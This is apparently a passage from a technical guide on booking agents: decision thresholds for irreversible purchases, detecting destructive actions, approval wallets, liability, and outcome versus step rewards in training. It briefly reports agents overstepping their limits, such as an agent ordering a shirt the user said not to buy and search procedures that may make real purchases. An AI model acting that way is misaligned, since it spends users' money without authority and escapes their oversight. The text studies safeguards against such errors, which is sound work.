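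The scorers also gave higher scores to proposals that chained several commands. In a booking, such a chain could enter the card number, open the summary page and press "Buy" before anything has checked the summary. A developer can prevent this by allowing only one browser command per proposal near a purchase, so the scorer sees the finished summary before it rates "Buy".

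## Deciding whether to take an action that cannot be undone

Before taking an irreversible action, an agent needs a rule for when to stop, based on how likely the action is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. Ranking the proposed actions isn't enough, because a ranking doesn't show when to reject them all.

### Buying or stopping

Suppose the right flight is worth $400 to the traveller and costs $340. A right booking then gains G = $60. A wrong one loses L = $340, because the ticket is useless and nobody will refund it. Stopping gains and loses nothing. If the ticket on the summary page is right with probability p, the average result of buying it is:

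pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p > L/(G + L), which is 340/400 = 85%. Buying gains $20 on average if p is 90% and loses $20 if p is 80%. The rewards used earlier, +1 for a right purchase and −1 for a wrong one, would set the threshold at 50%, which is far too low for this ticket.

*Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice assistants, calculates a similar threshold, which approaches 100% as a wrong action becomes more harmful. The paper also shows how small doubts add up. If an assistant has 95% confidence in each of three judgments (whether a request was meant for it, who was speaking and what the person said), its confidence that all three are right can be only 86%. A booking agent with the same confidence in the date, the route and the passenger's name would barely pass the 85% threshold.

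The loss can also exceed the price of the ticket. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits the corrections available later. If the agent then books a non-refundable $500 hotel to match the wrong flight, L is $840 and the threshold rises to 93%.

### Asking the traveller

The agent can also show the traveller the ticket and ask for approval. Suppose this takes time worth c = $2 to the traveller, and the traveller always notices a wrong ticket. The average result of asking is pG − c, because the agent never buys a wrong ticket.

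- Asking beats buying when (1 − p)L > c, which means p is below 1 − c/L = 99.4%.
- Asking beats stopping when pG > c, which means p is above c/G = 3.3%.

The agent should therefore ask unless it is almost certain either way. The 85% threshold only matters when the traveller cannot answer.

*CATWAY* (2026) derives the same choice between acting, asking and refusing for robots, and assigns different losses to different mistakes. With the paper's losses, a robot deciding whether a request is clear or unsafe should act without asking only if the chance that the request is unsafe is below 1 in 19. A booking agent could likewise assign a smaller loss to booking the wrong seat than to booking the wrong day.

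The table shows how the thresholds change with the purchase. The gains and losses are illustrative, and asking always costs $2.

| Purchase | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Buying beats stopping above | Buying beats asking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small item with no returns | $5 | $10 | 67% | 80% |
| Flight with a $50 cancellation fee | $60 | $50 | 45% | 96% |
| Non-refundable flight | $60 | $340 | 85% | 99.4% |
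| Non-refundable holiday | $600 | $3,400 | 85% | 99.94% |

The threshold for buying without asking depends on the size of the loss, so it is higher for the holiday than for the flight. The threshold for buying instead of stopping depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, which is the same for both. So a developer should not use one fixed probability for every purchase. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that decide when to offer help, finding that a fixed threshold on one probability may not be optimal if the actions also differ in other ways.

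Asking takes time as well as attention. If there is a 10% chance that the fare will disappear before the traveller replies, the agent's threshold for buying without asking should drop from 99.4% to 97.7%.

An automated check, such as a second model that reviews the ticket, is useful only if its answer could change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that even a free check is worthless outside a middle range of losses. Suppose a purchase has a 10% chance of being wrong, stopping costs $60 in missed benefit, and the checker is right 90% of the time. Under the paper's model, the check can help only if a wrong purchase would lose between $120 and $4,920. The agent should buy despite an objection if the loss would be smaller, and stop despite an approval if it would be larger, because the checker is not reliable enough to justify the larger risk.

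### Why a preference is not enough

These rules require a calibrated probability that the purchase is right. A pairwise scorer such as WebArbiter only ranks one action above another, so if it ranks "Buy" higher in 95% of its comparisons, that doesn't mean the purchase has a 95% chance of being right.

Overconfident scores can lead an agent to make purchases that lose money on average. In the earlier calibration example, purchases scored 0.9 were right only 72% of the time. If the score were accurate, the agent would gain an average of $20 per purchase, but it actually loses an average of $52.

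High thresholds are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of the purchases above a certain score are wrong, a developer needs about 510 independent test purchases, all of them right. Most developers will find it easier to require approval for every expensive, non-refundable purchase than to prove that the agent doesn't need approval.

### Recognising an irreversible action

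The agent also has to recognise a commit step before it acts. Besides the destructive actions described earlier, such as submitting a form or deleting an item, Dihan and colleagues distinguish three types of action in their WebOperator system:

- Safe actions include scrolling, opening a menu and moving to another page.
- Terminating actions end the task, usually with an answer.
- Invalid actions would cause an error, such as clicking a disabled button.

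Before each action, WebOperator checks for signs that the action might be destructive. It flags clicks on buttons, except those with labels such as "back", "search" or "refresh", and pressing Enter after filling in a field. After the action, it checks the requests the browser sent to the website. GET requests normally just fetch data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something on the server.

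The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. If the agent asked the user about every flagged action, nearly two-thirds of its questions would be unnecessary. That figure doesn't measure how many destructive actions the first check missed. The first check's rules can miss purchases because they ignore links, even those that say "Buy", and flag nothing when the user is not logged in. A guest could therefore buy a ticket without triggering the check. The second check might detect the purchase, but only after the airline has received the order.

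A trained model can use more of the page than its buttons and labels. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites and had trained annotators label each one by its consequences:

| Label | Consequences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial, and the user can undo them immediately | Following a link, typing a review without posting it |
| LOW | Minor, reversible and limited to the user | Adding an item to a cart, logging out |
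| HIGH | Significant or irreversible, possibly affecting others | Sending an email, deleting an account |

These labels are more useful for purchases than WebOperator's two main types, because they separate filling a cart from placing an order.

Without training on this data, general models missed many of the HIGH actions. OpenAI's o3 found 26 to 51% of them, depending on the test set and on whether it saw a screenshot or text. GPT-4o mini found 56 to 80%, but when it worked from screenshots it correctly labelled no more than 22% of the LOW actions. Zheng and colleagues then trained a 7B Qwen model on their labels, with these results:

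| Test set | Overall accuracy | Share of HIGH actions found |
|---|---|---|
| New actions on familiar websites | 86.7% | 83.2% |
| New websites of familiar types | 87.8% | 90.2% |
| Rarely visited websites | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| New types of website | 75.2% | 66.8% |

Relying on a detector that catches 90% of purchases can cost more than asking the user before every purchase. Suppose a booking agent reaches the summary page with the wrong flight 20% of the time, and the detector misses one purchase in ten. The agent then buys a wrong ticket without asking in 2% of bookings. These mistakes cost an average of $6.80 per booking, compared with $2 for always asking.

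The trained models also raised false alarms. They often labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH even when clicking it only opened the next page, and did the same with intermediate steps of a passport application. In the proposed system, users choose whether the agent pauses for both LOW and HIGH actions or only for HIGH ones, and they can approve, reject or change each action it pauses for. Someone who chose LOW would have to approve every addition to a cart.

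These results date from July 2025, but detection remained difficult in later tests. *OSGuard* (2026) tests whether models can identify unsafe and irrelevant actions by computer-use agents. DeAction, an existing detector, was right about 82% of the actions it labelled unsafe, but it found only 21% of the unsafe actions. On runs with deliberately added risks, the best model had an F1 score of 0.48 averaged over the labels. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect detector scores 1. "Unsafe" doesn't always mean irreversible, so this is only indirect evidence about purchases.

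Irreversible actions are easier to detect when agents call named functions, because developers can label each function in advance. Many functions come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own draft ratings for 481 functions. For 20 of them, the hints would have allowed an action without approval when the ratings required it. For another 41, the hints required approval and the ratings did not. Their classifier treats any function it doesn't recognise as irreversible. A developer could apply the same cautious default to unfamiliar buttons on a payment page.

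### Postponing an irreversible action

Once the agent can recognise destructive actions, it can explore the alternatives before taking one. Recognising them first matters in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* because its search executes up to five proposed actions on a page and scores the resulting pages. To return to an earlier page, it resets the website and repeats the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text or the scroll position.

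This works well on a test site. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 24.5% to 37.0%, while choosing among whole attempts levelled off at about 30%. But an airline's live website can't be reset. If "Buy" is one of the five proposals, the search may buy a ticket just to reach the next page, and repeating that sequence could buy another. The paper acknowledges that a deployed search would have to exclude actions such as placing an order, and suggests blocking them with a classifier or hand-written rules.

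WebOperator scores actions before executing them, using a checklist method based on Web-Shepherd. It normally tries safe actions before destructive ones. When booking a flight, for example, it can read the fare conditions or compare other flights before pressing "Buy". It may take a destructive action earlier if its list of waiting actions is too long or contains more than one destructive action.

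After a destructive action, WebOperator discards every earlier page from its search and starts a new search tree from the current page. Earlier pages may no longer be accurate. For example, a page that showed one remaining seat is out of date once the agent has bought that seat.

WebOperator also has a quicker way to go back. It jumps to the nearest earlier page that it can reopen by its web address, then repeats the remaining steps in a separate tab. If the pages don't match its saved copies, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged. The separate tab doesn't protect data on the server. If WebOperator misclassifies a purchase as safe and repeats it there, the repeated purchase still goes through.

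Dihan and colleagues tested these features by adding them one at a time to an agent based on GPT-4o. The table shows the results on 155 tasks from WebArena-Lite.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Several proposals per step, without tree search | 85 | 54.8% |
| With simple tree search | 80 | 51.6% |
| With destructive-action handling and saved return points | 80 | 51.6% |
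| With the rule for selecting actions | 91 | 58.7% |
| With backtracking in a separate tab | 93 | 60.0% |

Most of the gain came with the selection rule. Handling destructive actions and saving return points did not change the total number of tasks completed, because the agent completed four more on the forum site and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so it has no destructive actions to handle. The changes on both sites may be partly due to chance.

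The selection rule postpones destructive actions, but it also determines when the agent should finish. The experiment doesn't show which of these helped. If we treat the runs as independent, the gain of 11 tasks is only about 1.3 standard errors. The table reports only completed tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the agent made fewer harmful mistakes.

Postponing a purchase is also different from deciding whether to make it. When WebOperator has only destructive actions left, it executes the one with the highest score, however low. A developer can't just require a minimum score of 85%, because WebOperator adds together the scores of equivalent proposals. Three proposals to press "Buy", each with a score of 0.4, would get a combined score of 1.2. The agent would need a separate, calibrated estimate for the purchase.

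### Approval rules for shopping agents

A payment system can require approval without interpreting the page. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The wallet launched on November 13, 2026 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint.

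With this design, a purchase through the wallet needs approval even if the agent mistakes the "Buy" button for a harmless link. The wallet can't stop purchases with a card that a shop already has on file, or other irreversible actions such as sending an email.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa similarly expected most agent purchases to need the user's approval at first, through a notification. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

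In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that requiring approval for every purchase will not and should not last, because an agent that always has to ask is little more than a faster checkout button. This objection is reasonable for cheap purchases, since the table of thresholds shows that an agent should buy the small item without asking once it is more than 80% sure. For the non-refundable flight, the same calculation favours asking in nearly every case.

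Wagman's own proposal allows for this difference by having users give the agent a mandate that includes their priorities and when it must ask them, such as before buying anything non-refundable. A spending limit alone wouldn't stop the agent from buying a $340 ticket for the wrong day.

### Refunds and liability

Whether a mistaken purchase can be undone depends partly on who has to pay for it, and in late 2026 that is often the user. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026) explains that banks treat a purchase by an authorised agent as authorised by the user, much as if the user had lent someone a card. It names American Express as the only card provider that offered protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

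Wagman describes a case much like the flight example, in which an agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the payment and the airline delivered what the agent ordered. Existing dispute procedures may help, but they don't clearly establish who should bear a loss caused by the agent's judgement. OpenAI's terms leave returns to the merchant and keep the existing card protections.

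It can also be hard to prove that the agent ignored an instruction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a record of a valid order, the payment service has a record of the charge, and only the agent's provider has a record of the instruction. The retailer may have accepted the order based on access the user approved weeks earlier.

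The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of their actions. It would also direct the US standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. But it doesn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment. Wagman suggests settling liability in advance, for instance by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

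Refund terms affect the agent's decision. If the traveller had a 50% chance of recovering the full $340, the expected loss would be $170, and the threshold for buying when the agent has no one to ask would fall from 85% to 74%. An agent shouldn't assume such a chance just because a dispute procedure exists. If the card provider pays the refund, the loss moves to the provider, so an agent that becomes less careful because of the refund still causes the same damage.

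Waghmare and Sufi classify refunds as compensation because a refund doesn't necessarily restore the earlier situation. For example, a traveller may get the money back after the last seat on the right flight has sold.

The agent can sometimes pay to make a purchase reversible. Suppose a fully refundable ticket costs $30 more, the traveller can't be reached, and the agent is 90% sure of the flight. The non-refundable ticket gains $20 on average, while the refundable one gains 0.9 × $30 = $27, provided the traveller notices any mistake in time to cancel. If the traveller could answer, asking about the cheaper ticket would gain $52.

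### Users who approve without reading

All the calculations for asking so far assume that the traveller notices every mistake. The table shows the results without this assumption for an agent that reaches the right summary page 80% of the time.

| What the agent does | Average result per booking |
|---|---|
| Buys without asking | −$20 |
| Stops without buying | $0 |
| Asks, and the traveller notices every wrong ticket | +$46 |
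| Asks, and the traveller notices half of them | +$12 |
| Asks, and the traveller approves everything | −$22 |

In this example, asking is better than stopping only if the traveller notices at least about a third of the wrong tickets. If the traveller notices every mistake, asking is better once the ticket has a 3.3% chance of being right, but if they notice only half, the ticket needs a 75% chance. The agent should therefore try to correct a doubtful booking before presenting it for approval.

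Frequent requests for approval take users' time and may make them less attentive. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 1,209 recorded runs in which the agent had not been attacked. The rules would have produced 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. A simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have produced 1,895, so the more detailed classification did not reduce interruptions. The runs were recordings, so the experiment couldn't measure how many requests users would have read.

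For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight people who had supervised agents on tasks such as travel planning. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the result. Another complaint was that checking every step would be no better than doing the task oneself.

Zhou and colleagues then built a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time a task takes. It weighs the time spent on each check against the time needed to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred the scheduled checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time.

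The model assumes that the user can correct a mistake and redo the work, which is true of the first nine steps of the booking but not of the purchase. A developer could use such a schedule for the early steps and always add a check before "Buy".

That check should make mistakes easy to see. A fingerprint shows who approved a purchase, but not whether that person read the details. The approval screen could put the traveller's request next to the ticket and highlight any difference: "You asked for 12 June. This flight is on 13 June." The developer can show test users a mixture of right and wrong tickets and measure how many wrong ones they approve. The test should include as many approval requests as a real user would see, because people may read the first one more carefully than the twentieth.

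## How much an agent can learn from final results alone

A company that keeps records of its agent's bookings usually knows how each one ended, but not which clicks were good. Developers can turn these outcome labels into step scores, as described earlier. Whether paying for step labels would teach the agent anything more depends mainly on how the steps combine into the result. If the result is a sum of step rewards, outcome labels are enough in principle, although the developer needs more of them. If a single wrong step ruins the attempt, learning from outcome labels can require more data than any developer could collect.

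### Horizon and coverage

The horizon H is the number of steps in an attempt, so H = 10 for the booking. Coverage is how often the recorded attempts contain the actions a good policy would take. If the recorded agent never opened the fare conditions, neither kind of label can show whether opening them helps.

Jia and colleagues compare two measures of coverage:

- For single actions, take how often the good policy reaches a state and takes a given action there, and divide it by how often the recorded policy does the same. The coverage number C is the largest such ratio.
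- For whole trajectories, compute the same ratio for complete sequences of states and actions.

Both numbers are 1 if the recorded policy is the good policy, and higher numbers mean worse coverage. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the agent's choices don't affect which state comes next. The recorded agent chose at random, while the good policy always takes the better action. Each good action appears in half of the records, so C = 2. All ten good actions appear together in one record in 1,024, so the number for whole trajectories is 1,024.

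Jia and colleagues prove that an agent can learn from outcome labels without records that cover whole trajectories, even though each label describes a whole trajectory, as long as the total reward is a sum of step rewards. For step labels, which each describe one action, it is enough for the records to cover single actions.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Their method is least-squares regression. It looks for the step rewards r whose sums come closest to the recorded totals R:

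minimise Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)², summed over all recorded attempts

Suppose an agent picks a flight and then a seat, and the traveller gives each finished booking a single rating.

| Flight | Seat | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Middle | 0.6 |
| Evening | Aisle | 0.5 |
| Evening | Middle | 0.2 |

The two evening bookings show that an aisle seat adds 0.3, and the two middle-seat bookings show that the morning flight adds 0.4. The regression therefore predicts 0.9 for a morning flight with an aisle seat, which is the best combination, although no record contains it.

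The regression can't fully determine the individual rewards. It could give the flights 0.4 and 0 and the seats 0.5 and 0.2, or add 0.1 to both flights and subtract 0.1 from both seats. Each booking's total is the same in both cases, so the agent would make the same choices.

The prediction also assumes that an aisle seat is worth the same on both flights. If it isn't, the agent is in a different state when it picks a seat on the morning flight, and the records don't cover the aisle seat in that state. Jia and colleagues point out the extreme case of a language model whose actions are single tokens and whose state is all the text so far. The last state then contains the whole trajectory, so covering single actions is no easier than covering whole trajectories. A booking is less extreme because the agent can fill in a form in several orders and reach the same summary page, though a page with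 the wrong date is still a different state from one with the right date.

Their first theorem bounds the error of the regression. Let J(π) be the average total reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average that the fitted step rewards predict. Suppose there are n recorded attempts, all totals lie between 0 and 1, and the true step rewards are among the M candidates that the regression considers. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies:

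|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C(π) · log(M/δ) / n)

Four times as many attempts halve the bound. If the horizon doubles, the developer needs eight times as many attempts to keep the same guarantee, because n has to grow with H³. This growth is much slower than in the random example, where the number for whole trajectories doubled with every added step. Even so, an error of 0.1 with H = 10 and C = 2 requires 200,000 attempts, leaving out the constant and the logarithm. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many tasks will need far fewer.

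Jia and colleagues then split the records in half. They fit step rewards to one half, use them to label the other, and run any training method that needs step rewards. The fitted rewards have to be accurate for every policy the training might produce. If an action is rare in the records, one lucky outcome can make it look excellent, and the training may then favour it.

The paper also analyses a pessimistic version, which keeps every model of the task that fits the records about equally well and judges each policy by the least favourable one. This version only needs the records to cover the best policy. It suits an agent that spends money, since a high score under one model isn't enough to make the agent favour a rare action.

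### Why covering single actions is enough

Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel out in the records and then add up under a new policy. Suppose the regression overrates the morning flight by 0.1 and underrates the aisle seat by 0.1. The total is still right for a booking with both, but it is 0.1 too high for a morning flight with a middle seat, and the error shows up in any record of that booking.

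The proof generalises this idea, using the fact that what happens after the agent reaches a given state doesn't depend on how it got there. If the errors before a common state varied a lot between attempts, the later errors couldn't reliably cancel them, and the fitted totals would be visibly wrong. So if the totals fit well, the errors before each common state must add up to nearly the same amount on every route, and so must the errors after it.

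Errors can still be large in states the recorded policy rarely visited, but a new policy visits those states at most C times as often, so it spends nearly all its time in states where the errors can add up only a little. Jia and colleagues show that moving to the new policy multiplies the average squared error of the totals by at most about H³ × C.

### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

Instead of recovering the original step rewards, a developer can reward each step with an estimate of how much it helped. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy work for this purpose, even those of a bad policy. Besides the immediate reward, each advantage adds the average value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one. Over a whole attempt, the values of the intermediate states therefore cancel on average:

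average sum of advantages = average total reward − V(s₁)

V(s₁) is the average reward of the policy that supplied the advantages, so it doesn't depend on which new policy the developer trains. The policy with the highest sum of advantages therefore also has the highest reward.

Q-values don't cancel in this way. The paper gives a two-step counterexample, retold here with airlines. The agent chooses airline B or C and then buys one of two tickets. The current policy chooses B and buys a useless ticket. If it chose C, it would buy the worse of the two tickets there.

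| Choices | Actual reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, ideal ticket | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| B, useless ticket | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| C, better ticket | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| C, worse ticket | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

An agent trained to maximise the sum of Q-values would buy the better ticket from C and lose 1/3 compared with the ideal ticket. The sum counts C's ticket twice, once as a prospect when the agent picks the airline and again when it buys the ticket. The sums of advantages equal the actual rewards here because the current policy earns 0.

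This result is about training, and it gives no reason to prefer advantages when a running agent picks one action at a time. In the choice of airline, C has an advantage of 1/2 and B has 0, because the current policy would waste the visit to B. Q-values rank the airlines the same way, so best-of-N over actions would choose C with either score. It would earn 2/3, which is better than the current policy but worse than the ideal ticket. If the developer recomputed the scores for the improved policy, which would buy the ideal ticket at B, the agent would choose B.

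The developer also has to estimate the advantages. If the estimates have a root-mean-square error of e, the proof guarantees only that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most 2H√C × e, plus any shortfall from imperfect training. These estimates usually come from rollouts, which an agent on a live website often can't run.

### The cost of having one label per attempt

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) calculates how much more data outcome labels require. Each step's reward ranges from 0 to 1, so the total over H steps can reach H. With good coverage and outcome labels, learning a policy within ε of the best one takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts. The paper's algorithm achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. On the same reward scale, the result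 of Jia and colleagues would require about H⁵/ε².

The known lower bound for learning from step labels is on the order of H³/ε² attempts, where H is the number of steps and ε is the error. Compared with that bound, outcome labels require H times as many attempts or, with the same number of attempts, leave an error √H times as large. For a ten-step booking, that means ten times as many attempts or about 3.2 times the error.

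The hardest case in the proof is a simple task with H steps. At each step the agent picks one of two actions, which earn (1 + Δ)/2 and (1 − Δ)/2, and both lead to the same next step. The outcome label is either 0 or H, and a higher total reward makes H more likely. Replacing one worse action with the better one raises the chance of the label H by Δ/H. If Δ is 0.5, that is 5 percentage points with ten steps but only 2.5 with 20, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many attempts. The agent has nothing to explore and no uncertain consequences to predict, so all the difficulty comes from combining H rewards into one label.

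Ren and Xie get a similar result when the labels only record which of two finished attempts someone preferred. The number of attempts depends on H and coverage in the same way, but the constants can be much larger because people nearly always prefer an attempt that is far better, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

These results are for fixed records, but *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data. If the totals lie between 0 and 1 and the environment allows good coverage, outcome labels are again enough, and the number of attempts needed grows with H³/ε². The algorithm is optimistic, so it tries whichever policy could still turn out to be the best. On a live airline site, it would have to buy tickets to find out whether they are right.

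Chen and colleagues also construct two-step tasks in which the reward depends on d numerical features. An agent can learn these tasks from about d²/ε² attempts with step labels, but with outcome labels the number of attempts grows exponentially with d. Even a short task can therefore be hard to learn from outcomes if its rewards depend on the actions in a complicated way.

### Tasks in which every step must succeed

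Ren and Xie also study tasks in which the outcome is the product of the step rewards, r₁ × r₂ × … × r_H, rather than their sum. Each step is either right (1) or wrong (0), so one wrong step makes the outcome 0.

Such a task is like a lock with H switches, each with two positions. If the recorded policy set the switches at random in n attempts, then for any learning method there is a combination for which its expected success rate falls short of perfect by at least:

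¼ × (1 − n / 2^(H−1))

With H = 20, a random policy opens the lock about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). After 262,144 attempts, the guaranteed shortfall is still 1/8, and there is a 78% chance that every attempt has failed. Each failure rules out only one combination. With step labels, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination, because each label shows whether its switch was in the right position.

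The records cover each individual action well (C = 2), but they give the regression no usable signal, because moving one switch to the right position changes the outcome only if the other 19 are already right.

A developer could turn the product into a sum by including the switch positions in the state and giving a reward only at the last step. The theorem of Jia and colleagues would then apply, but its guarantee would be useless because C would rise from 2 to about a million. To cover the last action, the records would have to contain the right setting of the other 19 switches.

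Ren and Xie measure how much information the outcome loses by comparing two possible sets of step rewards. They add up the average squared difference between the rewards at each step, then divide the total by the average squared difference between the outcomes. For two 20-switch locks whose combinations differ in one switch, the ratio is 524,288. If the outcome were the number of right switches, the ratio would be 1. They prove that agents can learn some tasks with non-additive outcomes from a reasonable number of attempts if the largest such ratio is small and so is a second ratio, which measures how much these differences shrink in estimates of future reward.

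This suggests that an easy remedy is to grade the finished attempt in more detail. If the lock showed how many switches were right, about 20 random attempts would nearly always be enough to work out the combination. For a booking, a reviewer could mark the route, the date and the passenger's name separately. These marks are still outcome labels, because the reviewer looks only at the finished booking.

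### What the bounds mean for a booking

When an agent buys a booking, every detail has to be right at once, but until then it can go back and correct a date. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 20-step task, but later repairs 90% of its mistakes. Each step then ends up right 95% of the time, and the whole attempt succeeds about 36% of the time, instead of about once in a million. An agent that has to get 20 emails right can't repair the ones it has already sent.

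The success rate also depends heavily on how good the initial policy is. The table shows how often an attempt succeeds if the agent can't repair any mistakes.

| Chance that each step is right | Ten steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 70% | 1 in 35 | 1 in 1,253 |
| 88.7% | 1 in 3.3 | 1 in 11 |
| 97% | 1 in 1.4 | 1 in 1.8 |

The booking agent described earlier gets each step right 88.7% of the time, so it succeeds in 30% of its attempts. Ten attempts include at least one success 97% of the time. The right summary page followed by "Buy" appears in 30% of the records, so C is only about 3.3 at that step, even though the page depends on everything the agent has done. Such an agent's outcomes are informative, and the exponential bound has little relevance to it.

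That bound also assumes that the learner has no reason to prefer one combination over another. A language model that has read a request for 12 June already has a good reason to prefer that date, and what it learns from one booking can help with the next.

Collecting these outcomes needn't cost any tickets, because a reviewer can check the agent's drafts at the summary page.

Rollouts from intermediate states would locate mistakes faster. If the agent can't repair mistakes, it succeeds 55% of the time after five right steps and never after a wrong one. If ten rollouts from the same page all failed, the agent would almost certainly have made a mistake before reaching it. After an irreversible action, though, the developer can restart from an earlier page only in a simulator.

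Even in a simulator, rollouts would hardly help a random policy open the 20-switch lock. With the first ten switches set correctly, it would still succeed only once in 1,024 rollouts on average. Those ten switches have 1,024 possible settings to test, so the search would again take about a million rollouts. A single demonstration by someone who knows the combination would be enough to learn it.

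## Rewarding steps during training

Developers can also use step scores to train the agent. Kim and colleagues argue that a PRM is more reliable than an ORM for training because its signal is finer. The two papers they cite are about reasoning, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on their own scorer. Studies that did train agents support the narrower claim that step scores usually help if they contain reliable information about which actions are good, but may make the agent worse if it can earn them without making progress.

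### How a reward reaches each step

Most of these studies use policy-gradient training. The agent attempts a task, the software computes an advantage for each step, and an update makes steps with positive advantages more likely and steps with negative ones less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common choice for language models, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

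A = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Every step of an attempt gets the same A. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at a short booking with three steps: pick a date, pick a flight, press "Buy". One attempt succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each step of the successful attempt gets +1.5 and each step of the failures gets −0.5. If the agent picked the right date but the wrong flight in a failed attempt, training on that attempt also makes it less likely to pick the right date.

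Step scores can correct this. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, give each step a score p between 0 and 1 and add a credit to the advantage:

new A = A + w × (p − average p) / standard deviation of p

The average covers all steps in the group's attempts, and w sets the weight of the credit. With w = 1, an average score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the failed attempt might look like this:

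| Step | Advantage from the outcome | Score | Step credit | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the right date | −0.5 | 0.9 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Pick the wrong flight | −0.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Press "Buy" | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The update now favours the right date and pushes against the wrong flight three times as hard as before.

Given enough attempts, outcome rewards would also favour the right date, because it appears in more successes than failures. But when every attempt at a task fails, the agent learns nothing about that task from outcome rewards, because each attempt's reward equals the average. In the first round of training by Fan, Zheng and colleagues, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and on 14 of 16 shopping tasks.

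Outcome-only training can treat steps differently. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method, trains a second network to predict later rewards and uses the predictions to give each step its own advantage.

### Gains over outcome-only training

Four studies trained the same model with outcome rewards alone and with step scores:

- Phone apps: Chen and colleagues trained a 7B model with PPO, using GUI-Shepherd's scores in place of the final result.
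- Airline customer service: Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for choosing the same actions as a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.
- Household tasks and shopping: Fan, Zheng and colleagues used a commercial "decision model", which answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. For each step, they asked it whether the step had made progress. They call the method DM-PRM.
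- Questions that require several articles: Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, used fixed rules to check intermediate work, such as whether a cited passage supports a claim.

| Task | Untrained | Outcome rewards | With step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps (AndroidWorld) | 32.8% | 37.0% | 40.5% |
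| Airline service, tasks not used in training | 26.1% | 34.8% | 46.4% |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 7.6% | 66.3% | 90.0% |
| Shopping (WebShop) | 4.4% | 59.1% | 72.2% |
| Questions (HotpotQA) | 46.8% | 57.7% | 60.2% |

Step scores helped in every case, but some of the gains are uncertain. On the phone tasks, step scores beat outcome rewards by four tasks out of 116. On the 23 airline tasks, which were run three times each, the gain was eight successes in 69 trials. The agent solved seven airline tasks in all three trials, up from four.

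The household result is the strongest. DM-PRM outperformed GRPO in each of three training runs, and in rooms the agent had never seen, success rose from 63.7% to 92.9%. On WebShop, most test goals also appeared in training. When Fan, Zheng and colleagues kept the test goals out of training, the gain shrank from 13.1 points to 7.8. These models all have at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest agents of 2026.

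### Finer signals or better information

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of more frequent rewards, because the step scores also bring in knowledge that the outcome-trained agent doesn't get. For example, half of GUI-Shepherd's 52,000 human labels describe actions in AndroidWorld, the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues then tested the agent.

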